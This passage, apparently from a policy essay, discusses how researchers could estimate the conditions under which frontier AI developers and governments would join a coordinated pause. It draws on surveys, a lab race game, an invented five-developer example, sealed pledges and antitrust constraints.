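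People's willingness to support a slowdown in AI probably depends on which other countries they think are slowing down. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), 14,239 people in seven countries chose between proposed rules for AI. Overall, they were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose international rules than national ones, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) ran parallel surveys in the United States and China and found that people in each country trusted their own government most and the rival's least. An American might therefore take Britain's word that it had slowed down, but want inspections before believing China.

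Most polls about a pause don't mention other countries. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67 per cent of 1,509 Americans surveyed in 2025 favoured pausing work on systems that outperform humans at most tasks until stronger rules existed. Someone who would support a pause only if China paused too had no way to say so. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a more useful question, which asked American voters in April 2026 to weigh stricter rules against possibly losing the lead in AI. A majority chose stricter rules. Taken at face value, their answers mean they would support rules of that kind even if China didn't take part.

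The expert survey with the most relevant question is reported in *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, which covers 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. According to *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 93 per cent of them thought that developers should pause if a model's capabilities were dangerous enough. Because the question made pausing conditional on danger, the result doesn't show what the experts would advise if rivals carried on.

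*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence of how people react to a rival. In its laboratory game, 338 people raced in pairs. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but it raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. That chance could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

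The data did not support the researchers' predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, or that attitudes to risk would matter. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers found that players responded to each other. If a player had just chosen safe development and was level in the race, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds that the player would make an unsafe move in the next round by about 80 per cent. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks.

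This looks like conditional cooperation, but it is little evidence about thresholds, because a game with one rival cannot show whether two or four safe rivals would be enough to make a player choose safety. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. A five-player version in which people decided in advance how to respond to each possible group of safe rivals would be closer to the real problem.

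Another approach is to calculate thresholds from what each side stands to gain and lose. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a moratorium serves a state's self-interest once losing control of AI would be bad enough relative to the other payoffs. The model shows what could move a threshold, but to work out a particular government's threshold, a researcher would need to know how bad that government thinks a loss of control would be. Tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and AI companies, have a similar weakness, because someone who plays China reveals only what they think China would do.

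### Five developers and sixteen sets of rivals

Granovetter's model suits a crowd, where one rioter is much like another, but frontier developers are few and unequal. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, who counted at least five of them. If there are five, each has four rivals, and there are 16 possible sets of participating rivals. A question about how many rivals participate distinguishes only five cases, from zero to four, and treats all six possible pairs as the same.

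Here is an invented example:

| Developer | Condition for joining | Sets at which it joins, out of 16 | Fewest rivals it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 16 | 0 |
| B | A joins | 8 | 1 |
| C | Any three rivals join | 5 | 3 |
| D | A, B and C all join | 2 | 3 |
| E | A Chinese developer outside the group joins | 0 while that developer stays out | No number is enough |

The last column misleads in several ways. B needs only one rival to join, but that rival must be A, so B would stay out even if C, D and E all joined. C and D both need three rivals, but if A, B and E joined, C would be willing to join and D would not. E looks as if it would never join, because the list of rivals leaves out the one developer E cares about.

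Suppose that the Chinese developer stays out and the five decide one at a time whether to join, each after seeing who is already in. A joins and B follows. C waits because only two of its rivals have joined and it needs a third, while D waits for C. Participation stops at two, although four of the companies would be willing to take part together.

Exchanging conditional pledges solves this problem. All five companies submit their conditions at the same time and agree to honour them. An organiser provisionally includes every company, removes any whose condition the rest of the group doesn't meet, and repeats this until no more companies have to leave. E drops out, but C still has A, B and D, and D still has A, B and C, so four companies join. The procedure extends Reischmann's rule from numbers of participants to sets of participants.

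An organiser can also use the sets to see whose withdrawal would cause the most others to leave. If D withdraws from the group of four, C leaves too, but A and B remain. If A withdraws, B leaves, then C and D, and nobody is left. The Chinese developer could make an even bigger difference. If it joined, E would join too, giving C the third rival it needs to take part, and D would follow C. All five would then take part even without exchanging pledges.

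Asking about 16 sets is manageable, but adding the Chinese developer doubles the number to 32, and each of ten governments would have to consider 512. An interviewer can instead ask for the smallest groups that would be enough to make each developer or government join. B would name A alone, D would name A, B and C together, and C would list the four possible groups of three. This shortcut works only if nobody becomes less willing as more rivals join. A developer that saw a widespread slowdown as its chance to take the lead might join alongside two rivals but refuse alongside four, so the interviewer should also ask about a few larger groups. If such a developer took part, the organiser's procedure might not find a stable group.

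The question must also specify the action and the proof that others have taken it. For example, a survey could include the question, "Suppose that A, B and C have stopped training models larger than their current ones for six months, and outside evaluators with permanent access have confirmed it. How likely is your company to do the same within 30 days?" A separate question should cover how likely the company thinks A, B and C are to stop, so that researchers don't mistake pessimism about the others for a high threshold.

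### Six ways to get the answers

Researchers could question decision-makers, staff or officials, collect pledges, ask forecasters, or use records. These methods have different weaknesses:

| Method | Who answers | Incentive to overstate conditions | Competition law | Verification of others' restraint | When answers go stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential interviews | Executives and directors | Moderate, since answers may leak | Some risk if the interviewer passes answers on | The question can specify it | After a major release or incident |
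| Staff surveys | Employees, for themselves | Low | Little risk | The question can specify it | As staff leave or change their minds |
| Sealed pledges | Someone able to commit the organisation | Some, as protection against free riders | High risk for companies | Essential, because the pledge takes effect | On an expiry date fixed in advance |
| Choice-based surveys | Officials, for themselves | Low | Little risk | Researchers can vary it | When the government changes |
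| Forecasts | Outsiders | None for the developers | Little risk | The question must say who judges | Slowly, if forecasters keep updating |
| Past signings | The organisation, through its actions | Low, though it may stay out to bargain | Little risk | Records may show only signatures | When circumstances differ from those at signing |

### Interviewing the people who decide

A chief executive's answer isn't necessarily the company's. Directors or large investors might block a slowdown that the chief executive favours, just as a parliament can block a treaty. An interviewer could question several people at each company separately and see whether they name the same sets of rivals. If their answers differ, the estimate should be a range.

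Companies have the same reasons as governments to misstate their conditions. Confidentiality weakens those reasons because rivals and the public don't hear the answers, but executives may still worry about leaks.

Some obstacles have nothing to do with how many rivals join. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists profit motives and resistance from President Trump alongside competition at home and abroad. An interviewer can separate the effects of these obstacles by repeating the question with one of them removed, for example by asking whether the company would need fewer rivals to join if the White House had no objection, or if the company had already gone public.

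Lawyers may advise executives not to answer questions about their thresholds, because of antitrust law. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) quotes Omeed Assefi, acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, on making sure that AI companies don't break the law through information-sharing and collaboration. An interviewer who told one company what another had said might be helping them break it. Companies can ask the authorities for an opinion first, but according to Just Security this often takes months.

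Interview answers could soon be out of date. OpenAI's stated position changed within about three months, and the limit Amodei puts on slowing down without China depends on the size of the American lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. In the baseline version, the leader can pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, largely because the model sets the follower's catch-up time at 12 months. Since a real lead can shrink or grow quickly, interviewers would have to repeat their questions every few months.

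### Asking staff what would make them stop

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) proposes asking employees of frontier AI developers about their own thresholds. Each would consider a promise to stop working on more capable AI for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier developer made the same promise. A survey would first find out which values of N and K, or what other wording, they would accept. If enough employees were willing, a website would collect real pledges and keep the names secret until the condition was met. Nobody appears to have carried out either step.

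The survey could produce response schedules, because the researchers could ask each person about several values of N and K. But the rule for triggering the pledge lets the staff of any one company block it. If N were 100 and only 99 people signed at one of the seven companies on the proposal's list, nobody would have to stop, however many signed at the other six. The list includes two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose employees might face government scrutiny for signing. The website would also publish each company's total without naming the company, so a person who cared mainly about one rival could not tell how many of its staff had signed.

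Employees have good reason to keep their answers secret, because they might lose their jobs. Those on certain American work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor, according to the proposal. The organisers would need to check where people work without alerting their employers, and the proposal has no real solution for this. Even on *Pacing the Frontier*, a request for government help, 267 of the 1,134 signers (about 24 per cent) were anonymous when someone copied the list on 28 July.

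A list experiment would protect respondents better, but there are too few of them for a precise estimate. Even if all 1,386 people who eventually signed that statement took part, each half would have 693 people, and the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points by the same calculation as for the protest example.

Vignettes are more practical. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked 525 AI researchers to imagine that they worked at a technology company and had come to believe its largest AI model had subjective experience. Among those told that safeguards were in place, 56 per cent supported the project, compared with 22 per cent of those told there were none. A similar experiment could vary which rivals had paused. With about 175 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference is roughly 10 points, so the experiment could detect an effect as large as the one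 for safeguards, but probably not the difference between three rivals pausing and four.

Staff thresholds are different from company thresholds. They matter mainly because a company may be unable to continue if enough of its researchers walk out, and they will matter less as AI takes over more of the research.

### Pledges that a third party opens together

Each developer could give a trusted organisation a sealed document stating its conditions for taking part. The organisation would open all the documents together, work out the largest group whose conditions are all met, and announce that group. If no group forms, it could keep everything secret to avoid embarrassing anyone.

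Because the pledges take effect, a developer that exaggerates its threshold can lose a deal it wants. In the example, if C demanded four rivals instead of three, C would drop out and D would follow. Developers still have some incentive to overstate their thresholds. D might be content with A and B alone but still insist on C, so that C can't benefit from D's restraint without joining. As in Reischmann's experiments, a sealed pledge therefore shows a group that is enough for a developer, but not necessarily the smallest one.

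Someone also has to make sure developers keep their pledges. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would lock AI hardware into agreed rules for a fixed period. The owner could not cancel the rules early, and the device could prove to others that they were in force. Two rivals could each agree to the rules on condition that the other did too. If both promised to renew well before the period ended, each would have early warning if the other did not.

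*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable by placing assets with an independent third party as security. The politically realistic amounts may be too small to matter compared with the value of powerful AI. If the assets were returned on a fixed schedule, the country could wait to get them back and then break its promise. A country with powerful enough AI might also steal them back.

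For companies, the most serious obstacle may be American competition law. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) compares several versions of a pause. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself. A formal agreement to stop developing products could count as a restriction on output, which courts usually condemn without hearing any justification. Separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend, but they still let one company's test failure hold back another company's products. Sealed pledges would have much in common with both the formal agreement and the auditor contracts.

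Felstead adds that the commitment, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also make it easier to prove that competitors reached an agreement. An appeal to safety might not help. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, the Supreme Court rejected the defence. A court might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently, but companies would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out. A law that required developers to pause at certain thresholds would largely remove this legal risk.

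A trial run without binding pledges might be easier to defend legally, but the companies would have less reason to answer honestly. Governments can exchange conditional pledges without this legal problem, so the method may suit them better.

### Surveys of officials

Researchers could show officials pairs of AI agreements and ask them to choose one from each pair, as Gallego and colleagues did with members of the public. Each agreement would name its member countries instead of giving only their number, so that researchers could compare an agreement that includes China with one that does not. The agreements could also differ in who inspects the developers and how long the limits last. Officials would never have to state a threshold, which makes bluffing difficult, and each could judge many pairs. The study of trade treaties by Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues suggests that researchers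 can recruit a useful sample, at least in the United States.

Surveying the public instead would be easier, but the public's answers might differ from those of decision-makers. Lundgren and Tallberg compared respondents who had high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs with everybody else. The two groups did not differ significantly on national versus international rules, but the elite respondents put less weight on safety relative to innovation. These respondents were not officials, for whom the gap could be larger.

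Officials may also follow their government's current position, or have no view because their government has none. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that key groups may not take pacing seriously until the American or Chinese government treats it as a priority, or at least as a possibility. A survey conducted before then might find thresholds that would change as soon as either government took a position.

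### Forecasts and past signings

Without the developers' cooperation, forecasters could still estimate, for instance, how likely D is to accept a six-month limit if A, B and C accept it first. They would need a forecast for every set of developers that might accept first. Only one set will have accepted by any given deadline, so nobody could directly check the other 15 forecasts.

These forecasts also combine the influence of A, B and C on D with the effect of circumstances that all four share. If A, B and C all accept a limit, a frightening incident has probably occurred, and it would make D more likely to accept too. A forecast of 70 per cent could therefore be right even if D pays no attention to its rivals. It would help a little to ask forecasters what D would do if A, B and C accepted the limit for an unrelated reason, such as a court order.

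Past signings are better evidence of what a particular organisation will do, and each one can rule out many possibilities. Suppose that more participation never makes an organisation less willing to join. If B joined when only A had, B should be willing to join any of the eight sets of participants that include A. If C knew that A and B had joined and still stayed out, C should also refuse if only A, only B or nobody had joined, which settles four of C's 16 answers.

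But these inferences apply only to the same action in similar circumstances. Knowing who signed the Paris Call is almost no help in predicting who would accept a six-month pause. The bounds inferred from signings will become more useful if later agreements set dates and limits, and if someone records what each company expected before it signed.

### Whether publishing the estimates would change them

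Publication could change the outcome in the example without changing anyone's threshold. C and D would learn that they were waiting for each other and could offer to join together, although their lawyers might object. The poll in the norm-change experiment by Andreoni and colleagues helped in a similar way.

Publication could also make the estimates wrong. If companies knew rivals would read their answers, they would have more reason to exaggerate their conditions. The Chinese developer would learn that E, and perhaps the whole group, depends on it, and might demand something in return, such as access to advanced chips. A company that expected most of its rivals to slow down might race ahead, much as some protesters stayed home when they expected a large crowd.

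Leaving out the names would not help much, because with only five developers, readers could probably guess which one insisted on China's participation. A researcher could publish only the size of the group that seemed ready to join, which would encourage C and D without revealing anyone's conditions. To test the estimates without influencing the result, the researcher could leave them with a third party and publish them after the next agreement, when readers could compare them with the list of signatories.
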